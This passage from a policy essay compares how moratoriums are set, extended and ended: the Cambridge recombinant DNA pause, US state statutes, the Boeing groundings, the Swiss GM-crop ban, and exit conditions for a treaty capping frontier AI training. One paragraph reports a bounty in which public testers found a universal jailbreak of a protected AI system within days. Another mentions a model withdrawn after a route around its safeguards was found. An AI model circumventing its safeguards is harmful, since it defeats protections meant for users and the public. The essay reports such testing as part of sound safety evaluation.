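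Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, called hearings for June 23 and July 7. *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a Distillations podcast, plays recordings that show how badly the hearings suited technical evidence. Vellucci wanted a guarantee of zero risk, which no scientist could honestly give. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, replied that no such experiment was known to have produced a dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if one did. Clem later explained that he could not judge the scientific risk, so he had looked at how the guidelines came about. He objected that people with a stake in the research should not regulate it, an issue a councillor could judge without training in biology.

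Vellucci proposed a two-year pause. The council voted 5 to 4 for three months, according to *Current Opinion* (1976), by the Boston branch of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that opposed the research. California's four-fifths rule would have required eight votes. The group called the pause a "good faith" moratorium, and Time's *Doomsday* reported that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to it at the council's request, so it seems to have relied on their cooperation. Scheffler describes a pause on all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People complained at the time that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The complaint is probably the better evidence, since the group was objecting to the work that continued.

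The council also asked for a citizens' panel, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. City Manager James Sullivan told the council that he had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time lobbying the neutral members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He said he had also rejected a panel of biologists because they disagreed among themselves and few had an open mind. He chose residents with different backgrounds, including a nurse, an engineer, a former mayor and two doctors. The board could hire consultants with his approval, and could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' safety committees.

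*Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the health commissioner, the panel's original chair, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The panel was still not entirely neutral, because one member, Sheldon Krimsky, was close to Science for the People, according to Scheffler.

The board met for more than four months in both open and closed sessions. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians, and board members cross-examined experts on both sides. The council extended the pause by three months while the board worked. The board then unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under stricter rules than the NIH's.

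When the council received the report in January 1977, Vellucci wanted another 90 days, but the council gave him 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. Harvard's laboratory would not be ready before May, so the extra month delayed only MIT. On February 7, exactly seven months after the first vote, the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) 9 to 0. Vellucci voted for it after his own proposal for a total ban failed.

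The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding in Cambridge and added to them. P3 experiments had to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory, and the ordinance banned experiments that needed more containment than P3. Institutions had to write safety manuals, train their staff, put a community representative on their safety committees and try to detect whether the organisms had escaped into laboratory workers. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal, and violators risked a fine of $200 a day and the closure of their laboratory.

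### What the hearings changed

The council voted narrowly after two nights of hearings with much shouting, while the board reached a unanimous report after months of testimony. Krimsky argued, in comments that Park and Thacher printed, that the board had proved that citizens could understand a complex technical dispute, but he was judging his own panel. Better evidence comes from George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard scientists on opposite sides, who both praised the board's work to Dalton. Meselson nevertheless thought the weakened-bacteria rule was excessive, because he believed it would make even P4 experiments safe. A lay body can reach a sensible compromise and still set the safety margin too high or too low, and a hearing provides few ways to find out which.

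Residents were more useful on facts about the city. When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a Cambridge laboratory in 1980, the city reconvened the review board. Scheffler recounts that the board's questions revealed that many buildings near the site used wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were known to leak into basements. An expert committee in Washington would have been unlikely to ask about these pipes. Nobody could say whether the laboratory would connect to them, and Biogen promised to sterilize its waste before it reached the sewers.

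Organized interests also knew how to use the process. In 1976, Science for the People complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers, both for and against the research, at both council hearings. The group had its own reasons to complain, since it wanted a broader ban, but an applicant should not choose the witnesses who speak against it. Biogen later worked closely with the city on the revised ordinance of 1981, and its president said the result held "no surprises". The company accepted inspections and health monitoring, and in return it avoided a full annual public review of its permit. That may have been a fair bargain, but most residents cannot attend every meeting the way a company with millions of dollars at stake can. No citizens came to object when Biogen applied to expand in 1982.

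A pause can also influence the hearing that follows it. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took the scientists' willingness to stop as a sign of guilt. This is one man's recollection, but the same could happen wherever a council imposes a pause before holding a hearing on the danger. By the hearing, the members have told the public that the pause is necessary, and lifting it would mean admitting a mistake.

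Oversight was harder to sustain than the hearings. None of the new Biohazards Committee's members had served on the review board, and in December 1977 its chairman asked former board members what the committee's role should be, according to *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977). By 1979 the committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce the rules. Biogen's inquiry in 1980 revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the rules two years earlier.

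Officials can also hold a hearing after they have made up their minds. The Genetics Institute, another biotechnology company, sought approval for a Cambridge site in 1982. Its chief executive recalled that Mayor Vellucci met him privately before the vote and said he would "roast" him at the public hearing, but told him not to worry, because he wanted the company in the city. Requiring the city to answer the main objections in writing, as the FDA must answer a company, would not have changed Vellucci's mind, but the city would have had to give residents its actual reasons. Washington's statute requires a council to hold a hearing and adopt findings, but not to reply to anyone who spoke.

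## How a pause ends: dates, conditions and defaults

The Cambridge council first set its pause on recombinant DNA research at three months, and it had to vote twice more to extend it until its ordinance was ready. If the council had missed either vote, the universities could have resumed their experiments. Alexandria's open-ended ordinance of 1931 would have stayed in force even if the city had never finished its zoning.

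The default is what happens to a pause if nobody acts. It matters because officials are often late, as they were at Lake Tahoe. Under most moratorium statutes, the pause lapses by default, whereas aviation regulators often ground an aircraft they consider dangerous until its maker has fixed it.

### How long the statutes allow

The table compares the limits in five states with section 303 of the Clean Air Act, which FindLaw's *Emergency powers* reproduces. Section 303 lets the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issue a provisional order for a polluter to stop in an emergency. It is not a moratorium law, but it has one of the strictest time limits.

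| Law | First period | Extensions | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 45 days | 10 months and 15 days, then 1 year; or 22 months and 15 days at once, if notice and a hearing came first | About 2 years |
| Washington | 6 months, or up to 1 year with a work plan | 6 months each | No limit stated |
| Michigan, interim zoning | Up to 1 year | Up to 2 years in all | 3 years |
| Oregon, compelling need on urban land | Up to 120 days | Up to 6 months each | No limit stated |
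| North Carolina | A reasonable period, with a stated end date | Must also be reasonable in length | The time needed to resolve the problem |
| Clean Air Act, section 303 | Up to 60 days | 14 days if the EPA sues in time, or longer if the court allows | Up to the court |

A California city cannot avoid the two-year limit on a pause by letting it run out and adopting the same one again the next day. Under the text on FindLaw, a later interim ordinance that covers the same property ends when the first one does. The city may adopt a new one only in response to a different event or set of circumstances.

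The Washington State Legislature set no limit on the number of six-month renewals, so a county can continue a pause for years if it holds a hearing and adopts findings for each renewal. Oregon also sets no limit on the number of extensions. In Public.Law's text, Oregon's 120-day limit applies only to urban land where the council relies on compelling need. The section itself sets no number of days for rural land or for a shortage of public facilities.

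Michigan's limit is firmer. *What Are Zoning Moratoriums?* (2026), a page by the law firm Dalton and Tomich, treats three years as the maximum for any temporary zoning restriction, and notes that a local government can renew one by resolution with no further statutory procedure. But a township that already has zoning may not be able to rely on those three years, because the law's section on temporary restrictions covers only first zoning ordinances.

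The North Carolina General Assembly set no fixed maximum for a pause, so the limit depends largely on the council's own schedule. A council that plans four months of drafting would struggle to defend a year-long pause. The drawback is that neither the council nor a landowner can know in advance how long a pause a court will accept, as they could with a fixed limit such as 45 days.

An EPA order under section 303 lapses after 60 days unless the agency has sued by then. Keeping the order in place much longer requires a judge's approval, whereas a city council can extend a moratorium largely on its own authority.

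### What happens if nobody acts

Suppose the town from the earlier example pauses hydrogen stores on January 1 to test the soil and write safety standards. In March the soil contractor goes out of business, and nobody hires another.

| Kind of ending | The pause lasts | Result if the work stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Until June 1 | The company can build on June 1, although nobody has tested the soil |
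| Exit condition | Until the council adopts safety standards | The pause continues indefinitely |
| Exit condition with a final date | Until the council adopts safety standards or until December 31, whichever comes first | The pause ends on December 31 |

If the council instead adopts its standards in April, both pauses with a condition end then. The pause with only a fixed date runs until June unless the council repeals it earlier.

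The Tahoe compact's building ban was to end when a condition was met, or on May 1, 1983 at the latest. Developers gained a few months at most from that deadline, because the planning agency imposed its own suspension that August. A final date protects people only if it also binds the other bodies that could impose the same pause.

If a pause ends on a condition, someone has to decide whether the condition has been met. That is easy when the condition is a public act, such as the adoption of Alexandria's zoning. If the pause lasts "until the technology is safe", whoever decides has to settle the whole dispute over safety.

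### A simple model of the default

A short calculation helps to show when lapse is the better default. Suppose that the end date arrives and nobody has acted. Let:

- *p* be the chance that a serious danger remains
- *H* be the cost of letting the activity resume if the danger remains
- *B* be the cost of continuing the pause if the danger has gone

If the pause lapses, the expected cost (the cost multiplied by its probability) is *pH*. If the pause continues, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Lapse by default is therefore better when

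*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*

which is the same as saying that *p* is less than *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

In the hydrogen example, suppose building on dangerous soil would cause an average of $30 million in fire damage, and a needless six-month delay would cost the company and its customers $2 million. The threshold is 2 ÷ 32, or 6.25%. If the chance of danger is 5%, the expected cost is $1.5 million if the pause lapses and $1.9 million if it continues, so lapse is better. If the chance is 10%, the figures are $3 million and $1.8 million, so the pause should continue.

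The threshold falls quickly as the possible harm grows. If *H* were 1,000 times *B*, a 1 in 1,000 chance of danger would be enough to justify continuing the pause. This may explain why zoning law and aviation have opposite defaults. Zoning pauses mostly concern problems like traffic and water supply, where a few months of unwanted building does limited damage, while an aircraft with an unexplained fault can kill everyone on board.

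The model leaves out what people can infer when officials let a pause expire. A council that hears of new leaks will probably extend the pause, so if it doesn't, the danger may well be small. That inference is weaker where extensions are hard to pass. Under California's four-fifths rule, a pause could lapse even if three of a council's five members are sure that the danger remains.

It also treats *B* as a single sum, although the losses from a pause with no set end date grow every month. Allowing one short extension by default, after which the pause lapses, would limit those losses. *H* is not fixed either, because it depends on whether officials can act again later. Letting the company build is less risky if the town can close a leaking store within a day than if the company has gained a vested right to stay open.

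People also behave differently once they know the default. If the pause lapses by default, officials have a reason to hurry, and the company has a reason to delay handing over its soil data. If the pause continues by default, the company hurries to prove its case and officials can take their time, as the FDA can when it misses its deadline for answering a company under a clinical hold. The model also adds up losses that fall on different people, so the default with the lower total loss could still be worse for a family that lives beside the tanks.

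### How the Boeing groundings ended

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 without setting a date for either to return. A grounding applies to every airline that flies the model, so it is more like a moratorium than an FDA hold on one company's trial is.

On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston. On January 15, after a battery warning and signs of smoke, the pilot of an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the model the next day. Its order, published in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2013), required operators to modify the battery system, or take other action, "before further flight", using a method that the agency's Seattle certification office had approved. The end of the grounding therefore depended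 on a repair, but the FAA (2013) acknowledged in April that no design solution had been available when it issued the order.

Boeing found one without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. A staff memo in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Lessons Learned from the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013) explains that a short circuit in one battery cell had spread to others, but that Boeing had only narrowed the cause of the short circuit to four or five possibilities. The company therefore proposed three layers of protection, meant to work whichever possibility was right:

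1. Changes to the cells, the charging system and the manufacturing process made it less likely that a single cell would fail.
2. Extra insulation made it less likely that one failing cell would damage the next.
3. A sealed steel enclosure, with a duct to the outside of the aircraft, kept heat and smoke away from passengers and electronics if the battery failed anyway.

The FAA approved Boeing's plan on March 12, authorized test flights on March 25 and approved the final version on April 19. On April 26, 100 days after the grounding, it issued a new directive that made the changes mandatory and allowed modified aircraft to fly. The FAA had inspectors where crews did the work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA approves fix for Boeing 787 battery*. EASA, the European regulator, separately certified the design change (*The Agency today approved the design change of the Boeing 787-8*).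 Ethiopian Airlines returned the first aircraft to service on April 28, and by June 5 all 50 were flying again.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, was still working on its final report. In *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, its report on the Boston fire, the NTSB eventually blamed Boeing for failing to design against the worst effects of a short circuit. It also blamed the FAA, which had approved the fix, for missing the deficiency when it certified the aircraft.

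That was a larger concern with the 737 MAX. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that China and the European regulator grounded the model before the FAA did. He describes the fault as a flaw in the whole system, involving automated flight control software and how it interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process.

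The FAA's grounding order of March 13, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), applied until the agency rescinded or modified it. The head of the FAA was to do so, as appropriate, on finding that the ban was no longer necessary to address an emergency. This condition was vague, and Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported that the agency declined to speculate about how long the grounding would last. The order did let the FAA permit flights without passengers for testing and repairs, which Boeing needed to show that a fix worked.

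The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) sets out the checks that followed:

- **November 2019 to August 2020:** Tests examined how new software, which relied on two flight control computers at once, coped with failures.
- **December 2019:** Crews from four airlines took part in tests of pilot workload.
- **June and July 2020:** The FAA and Boeing flew the certification tests.
- **August and September 2020:** The FAA took public comments on the design changes, while regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped it test the new pilot training.
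- **September 30, 2020:** FAA Administrator Steve Dickson flew the aircraft for two hours.
- **November 17, 2020:** The FAA approved the design and received the final report of a technical advisory board.

The board was only partly independent. Its members had not worked on the original certification, but some came from the FAA, along with others from NASA, the Air Force and a federal transportation research center. The foreign regulators were probably the stronger check, since each could keep the aircraft out of its own airspace if the FAA's review did not convince it.

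Dickson lifted the grounding on November 18, after 20 months, while the Ethiopian accident investigation was still open. The FAA's rescission, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), allowed newly certified aircraft to fly at once if they met the other requirements, such as pilot training. The existing US fleet had to wait two more days for a directive to take effect, and each aircraft then needed the required modifications before it could fly. The FAA also individually inspected the aircraft that Boeing had built during the grounding.

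No single time limit would have suited all of these cases. A six-month grounding of the 737 MAX would have expired in September 2019, before the first round of failure tests was complete. The same limit would have kept the 787 on the ground until July 2013, almost three months after the FAA approved a repair.

Having no end date left the airlines uncertain, and the FAA conceded that the 787 grounding was a significant economic burden on them. The uncertainty was tolerable partly because airlines can often put other aircraft on a route, and because Boeing had strong reasons to finish quickly. If Boeing had abandoned either model, the grounding would have continued permanently. The FAA also had written safety standards and a particular design to test against them. Perez finds no counterpart to this sequence in AI governance, although Anthropic's model Fable 5 returned in stages in 2026 after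 the company blocked a way around its safeguards.

### Conditions for relaxing an AI agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how governments could write exit conditions into a treaty on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Meeting a relaxation condition raises the cap, and meeting a termination condition ends the agreement.

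Earlier treaties give little guidance. Finke surveyed nine, on weapons and the environment, and found that none sets out criteria for ending the treaty because it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly deal with a country that wants to leave before then. He therefore proposes four tests for a good condition:

- **Accuracy:** The condition tracks the real risk, even if companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer.
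- **Verifiability:** All the parties can tell whether the condition has come true, from evidence that they trust.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** A country has a plausible way out if its own view of the risks changes.
- **Precedent:** Similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. These are his grades for the main candidates:

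| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

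Some arms control treaties have a fixed time limit. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term, and the two countries extended it by five years in 2021, two days before it would have expired. The weakness of a fixed limit is that it expires whether or not the risk has fallen. Finke warns that if AI developers are confident that nobody will renew a pause, they can spend its last months preparing to expand as soon as it ends. This would lead to the race that Judge Way feared, but at the end of the pause instead of the start.

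A withdrawal clause lets a country leave if extraordinary events threaten its interests. The United States used one in 2002 to leave a treaty that limited missile defenses. North Korea used another to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members do not recognize its departure. Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement, because the fastest frontier data center took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, the members could respond before that country caught up. The notice period would need to be shorter if construction became faster.

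Progress in preparedness is the condition that most resembles the Boeing groundings. It includes research on AI safety and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. An expert council could judge whether there had been enough progress, but someone would have to decide what question it should answer. If it estimated the overall chance of catastrophe over 25 years, for example, governments might reject the estimate because they weigh unemployment and rogue AI differently. Finke instead suggests a list of specific problems for researchers to solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

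Specific tests can also mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic offered rewards to people who could make a protected AI system produce harmful output. In about 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases with a single approach. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result might have raised the cap because of a defense that was about to fail.

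Finke recommends none of these specific tests, so he gives his high grade for accuracy to a condition that nobody has yet written. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because the FAA tested the aircraft that would carry passengers again, whereas an expert council would have to judge models that the treaty had kept anyone from building. What the council had to judge would also keep changing, because better data and algorithms would make models more capable even under an unchanged cap.

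His solution is to start with a date and work out the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, and a new organization would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the agreement, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Under this plan, the pause lapses by default, because extending it requires the parties' consent. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. This is hard to reconcile with Finke's assumption that the parties regard AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war. With an *H* that large, continuing the pause is the better choice under the simple model even if the remaining chance of danger is very small. The best reason for letting the pause lapse is that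 governments may not sign an agreement that another country could prolong against their will. Finke suggests that a chosen group of the parties could approve the move to the next phase if unanimity seems too unlikely. Countries outside the group would then lose their veto, which would give them a reason not to join.

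## Renewal and the duty to make progress

A pause that lapses by default can become permanent only if officials keep renewing it, but renewal is often the easier choice. Ending the pause can look like admitting a mistake, and some of the companies it stopped will have invested elsewhere, so fewer remain to object. If the permanent rules are still unwritten, ending the pause also lets in everyone who has been waiting to apply. Other people may have begun to profit from the pause, as some Swiss farmers have from a 21-year-old ban on genetically modified crops.

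A legislature can make renewal harder by requiring a new hearing, new findings, new facts, proof that officials have made progress during the moratorium, or a larger majority. It can also limit the number of extensions. Oregon, North Carolina, Washington and California each use a different combination of these limits.

### Four renewal clauses

| State | New hearing | Reason for more time | Work done so far | Limits |
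|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon (compelling need, urban land) | Yes | A finding that the problem still exists | A finding of reasonable progress | Six months per extension |
| North Carolina | Yes, if the total exceeds 60 days | New facts and conditions that warrant an extension | All reasonable and feasible steps that the first ordinance proposed | A reasonable length |
| Washington | Yes | Findings of fact, with no required content | No requirement | Six months per renewal |
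| California | Yes | A current and immediate threat | A written report on measures taken | Two extensions at most, each by a four-fifths vote |

Washington's renewal clause is the easiest to satisfy. The Washington State Legislature's text requires a council to hold a hearing before it renews a moratorium, although the hearing on a first moratorium may come after the council adopts it. But the council can renew without showing that it followed a work plan.

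California's report is due ten days before the pause expires, or on day 35 of a first 45-day pause. In FindLaw's text of the section, the report must describe what the council has done about the condition that led to the pause. The section doesn't require a minimum amount of work, so a council that has done very little can report that and still extend the pause. The cap on extensions is a firmer limit, and a city cannot avoid it by adopting the same pause again.

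To extend a moratorium, an Oregon city must demonstrate that "reasonable progress is being made to alleviate the problem". It must also give the state's land department 14 days' notice of the hearing, rather than the 45 required for a new moratorium. According to the case notes on Public.Law, an Oregon court held in *Thunderbird Hotels v. City of Portland* (2008) that a city cannot amend a moratorium without following the procedure for adopting one. This makes it harder for a city to lengthen a moratorium by calling the extension an amendment.

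The North Carolina General Assembly gave the work plan the most legal force by barring a council from extending a moratorium if it skipped a feasible step in its own schedule. But the rule also gives councils a reason to promise little at the start.

In the earlier example, a town paused buried hydrogen stores to test its soil, and its contractor went out of business in March. If the town didn't hire another contractor, the council would probably fail the Oregon and North Carolina tests in June, because it could have found a replacement. In Washington, the council could renew the moratorium after holding a hearing and finding that the soil was still untested. In California, it could report what had happened and extend the moratorium by a four-fifths vote.

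If the contractor worked throughout but the clay needed two more months of measurements, the council could show the progress that Oregon requires. North Carolina would also require new facts, and a court might not count slow tests as a new fact. The pause could end even though the council had done everything it promised. Owens summarizes the North Carolina clause a little loosely, as a duty to set out any new facts that warrant an extension, but the statute makes new facts a condition of extending the pause.

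### West Hollywood's extension

California sets a higher standard for extending a pause that blocks multifamily housing. A city must identify a significant, quantifiable effect on public health or safety, based on written standards or conditions that existed when it adopted the ordinance. It must also find that the pause is necessary and that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Substantial evidence must support these findings.

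Developers in West Hollywood were proposing to replace old apartment buildings with condominiums. One company, Hoffman Street, wanted to demolish 16 apartments and build 17 condominiums. The city council wanted each site to provide more homes, and wanted those homes to be smaller and cheaper. In June 2007 it stopped approvals of most new multifamily buildings in two zones unless they met interim standards. Six weeks later it extended the pause by ten and a half months, repeating some of its earlier findings and adding that pending projects would produce a smaller net gain in homes than recent ones had.

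Hoffman Street and another developer sued that October and lost in the trial court. On appeal, *Hoffman Street, LLC v. City of West Hollywood* (Croskey, 2009) held that the extension was invalid. The council had described a general need for affordable housing, but it had not identified a specific effect on health or safety, cited any written standard or made a finding about alternatives. The usual finding of a current and immediate threat could not make up for these omissions.

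The ruling came 28 months after the extension. By then it had expired and the city had adopted permanent zoning rules, so the city argued that the court had nothing left to decide about the extension. Croskey ruled anyway, because disputes over such short measures usually end before an appeal is decided. The developers could pursue their remaining claims, including one for damages, in the trial court, but no judge had lifted the moratorium while it was in effect.

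### Switzerland's five extensions

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops on November 27, 2005, against the advice of the government and parliament. The yes vote was 55%, according to Buhl in *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*. The ban covers commercial planting but not laboratory work, field trials or imports of approved GM food and animal feed. Its supporters wanted time to learn about the risks but also wanted to protect farming without GM crops.

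*Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* (Isliker, Fischer and Hettich, 2026) traces how the reasons changed. The Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* gives several of the dates.

| Decision | End date | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote, November 2005 | November 27, 2010 | Research into risks, GM-free farming, openness toward consumers |
| First extension, proposed July 2009 | November 27, 2013 | Time to finish a research program and write rules for growing GM and other crops side by side |
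| Second extension, made with the farm policy for 2014–2017 | End of 2017 | Public skepticism, GM-free farming as a mark of quality |
| Third extension, proposed June 2016 | End of 2021 | The same, and doubts about keeping GM and other crops apart |
| Fourth extension, adopted March 2022 | End of 2025 | Legal questions about newer techniques, and time to see what the EU would do |
| Fifth extension, adopted June 2025 | End of 2030 | Time to pass a law on the newer techniques |

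The first extension had the best justification. A national research program on GM plants began in December 2005, a month after the vote, but its final report was not due until mid-2012. In *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, set out its plan to add three years to the moratorium so that the program could finish and officials could use the results. Every canton supported the extension, while researchers opposed it.

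In 2012 the program's steering group concluded that GM plants were in principle no riskier than conventionally bred ones, but Parliament still extended the moratorium. By then people were benefiting from the ban. *20 Jahre Gentechmoratorium* (2025), by SAG, a group that campaigns against GM farming, points out that several Swiss food labels guarantee GM-free production and calls this a selling point for the whole industry. That may be worth a lot to farmers, but no finding about risk could remove this reason for keeping the ban.

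The next new reason was CRISPR, a method of editing DNA at chosen points, published in 2012. Plants edited this way typically contain no genes from other species, and some are practically indistinguishable from conventionally bred plants. The government concluded that the moratorium nevertheless covered them. In its 2021 proposal, the Swiss Federal Council asked for time to decide how to regulate them. The Swiss federal government's *Erläuternder Bericht zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2020) had also cited the continuing lack of political consensus to lift the ban.

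Parliament agreed in 2022 but attached a duty to make progress. The government had to submit a draft law on certain plants from the newer techniques by mid-2024, which would have left parliament about 18 months to debate it. The lower house's science committee reports in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024) that the government moved the date to mid-2025, largely because it wanted to study an EU proposal, and then to early 2026, after it decided to write a separate law.

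The committee proposed two more years, to the end of 2027, and wrote that the extension should not slow the drafting. It skipped the usual public consultation because it already knew everyone's position and expected to learn nothing new. The government wanted five years, and both chambers agreed. The lower house voted 153 to 42, according to Swissinfo, and nobody in the Senate voted against. The business federation economiesuisse complained that the government had failed to carry out a clear instruction from parliament.

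According to Swissinfo, the worry behind the vote was that there would be a "legal vacuum" if the moratorium ended before the new law was ready. This worry seems overstated. Isliker and colleagues explain that anyone who wanted to market GM seed would still need a federal license, and would first have to assess the risks and run field trials.

SECB's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* confirms that the ban now runs until the end of 2030, when it will have lasted 25 years. The government's 2025 draft could end it earlier for some crops, because it would exempt plants made with the newer techniques if they contain no foreign genes. Pressure to loosen the ban has grown since the EU introduced new rules for such plants. In ETH Zürich's *Bruno Studer, wann kommen in der Schweiz trockentolerante CRISPR-Nutzpflanzen auf den Acker?* (2026), Studer, a professor there, warns that a separate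 Swiss path would mean more bureaucracy. Opponents of GM food have filed an initiative for stricter approval rules, with more than 133,000 signatures by their own count, according to Bluewin's *Neue Initiative will Gentech-Fleisch verbieten*.

Isliker and colleagues argue that precaution can justify the moratorium only while the science is uncertain. They add that a long pause can slow the research meant to end it. Applying for a Swiss field trial takes about half a year of work, and the decision takes about another half year. With no prospect of selling the crop afterward, applied researchers have less reason to apply.

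### The EU's undeclared pause

The EU stopped approving new GM products in October 1998 without formally adopting a moratorium. That spring it had authorized MON 810, the maize that Italy later banned. In June 1999 five member states declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Companies could still apply, but none received final approval. The pause had no end date or findings, and no renewal vote at which anyone could object.

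The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified products. The EU denied that it had a moratorium, but in 2006 a WTO panel found that it had operated one in practice from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was set up. The WTO's Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, requires members to complete their approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 product applications it examined.

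The panel set no maximum number of months. It looked at whether the EU had a good reason for the time it took. It rejected the wait for better legislation and the limits of the science as reasons for putting off every decision, because the EU could have refused an application, approved it with conditions or adopted a provisional ban. The panel accepted that a general halt might be justified while regulators assessed new evidence that raised doubts about all GM products. It did not decide whether GM products are safe. The EU had resumed approvals in 2004, so this ruling, like the one in West Hollywood, came after the pause had ended.

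Switzerland's pause is openly declared and has an end date, but it may still conflict with trade law. The science committee argues that the 2006 ruling does not automatically apply, because the Swiss ban is narrower than the EU's was. The government holds that nobody can say conclusively whether the ban complies. After the fourth extension, the United States and Canada objected that the ban did not comply and called it protectionist.

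### The WTO's test for provisional measures

Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement lets a country restrict a product before it has enough evidence for a full risk assessment. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, divided the article into four requirements. A country must meet all of them:

1. **Insufficient evidence:** The relevant scientific evidence is not sufficient.
2. **Available information:** The country bases the measure on the pertinent information that exists.
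3. **Search for more:** The country seeks the additional information necessary for "a more objective assessment of risk".
4. **Review:** The country reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The article sets no end date, but the duties to search and to review last as long as the measure does, so they serve much of the purpose of a renewal clause.

The 1999 case concerned Japanese rules against the codling moth, a fruit pest. Exporters had to test their treatment separately on each variety of a fruit, even if it had already worked on other varieties. Japan had gathered some information, but none on whether the treatment's effect depended on the variety. The Appellate Body held that this did not meet the duty to search. The duty to review the rule had existed only since 1995, but the Appellate Body held that Japan had already taken too long because the missing information was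 fairly easy to get. How long a review may reasonably take depends on how hard the information is to get and on the nature of the measure.

Article 5.7 sets a better test of progress than North Carolina's in one respect, because it requires the work to bear on the risk. Under North Carolina's test, a council can complete every step in its schedule without finding out whether the danger is real.

The requirement that evidence be insufficient can also end a measure. The 2006 panel rejected nine national bans by six EU countries because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the products. In a later Japanese case, about apples, the Appellate Body had explained that evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, not merely because some uncertainty remains. If Article 5.7 applied to the Swiss moratorium, the research program would have helped the government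 defend the first extension, but its results would have made the later ones harder to defend.

### Empty formality or honest delay

Renewal can look like a formality, and the officials who have fallen behind schedule are usually the ones who decide whether to extend the moratorium. Norwalk extended its pause on shelters with essentially its original findings, and the Swiss committee saw no point in asking the public again.

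But most pauses do not last decades. Owens cites a 2008 survey in which nearly 20% of the North Carolina cities and counties that replied had adopted a moratorium in the previous three years, typically for six months. The survey is weak evidence that renewal is harmless, though, because the state had already enacted its strict rules in 2005.

Research done in good faith can also overrun. The Swiss program started almost at once and still could not have reported before the original end date. The Cambridge review board on recombinant DNA needed more than its first three months, and the city had a working ordinance after seven. A ban on all extensions would have ended both pauses shortly before the work produced results.

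In both of those cases, officials wanted time to finish a task they had taken on at the start. The later Swiss extensions rested on new tasks, or on a preference for GM-free farming that completing a task would not satisfy. A new reason can be a good one, and CRISPR did raise questions that voters had not considered in 2005. But the government should have to treat an extension for a new reason as a new pause and justify it from the beginning, as California requires when a city wants another interim ordinance for the same land. If the real reason is that most people do not want GM crops, parliament could debate a permanent ban, which would have to survive the constitutional objections about economic freedom that Isliker and colleagues raise.

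Under a strict progress rule, a town that neglects its soil tests can lose its moratorium. The people living beside the hydrogen tanks then bear the risk, while the officials who neglected the tests lose very little. A short extension is a better response than a lapse or a long renewal, because it keeps the protection in place and makes the officials account for themselves again soon. The Swiss committee proposed a two-year extension, which would have brought the government back to parliament by the end of 2027. Parliament instead chose an extension three years longer, even though the government had already missed its deadline.

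## Exemptions for existing projects, pending applications and hardship

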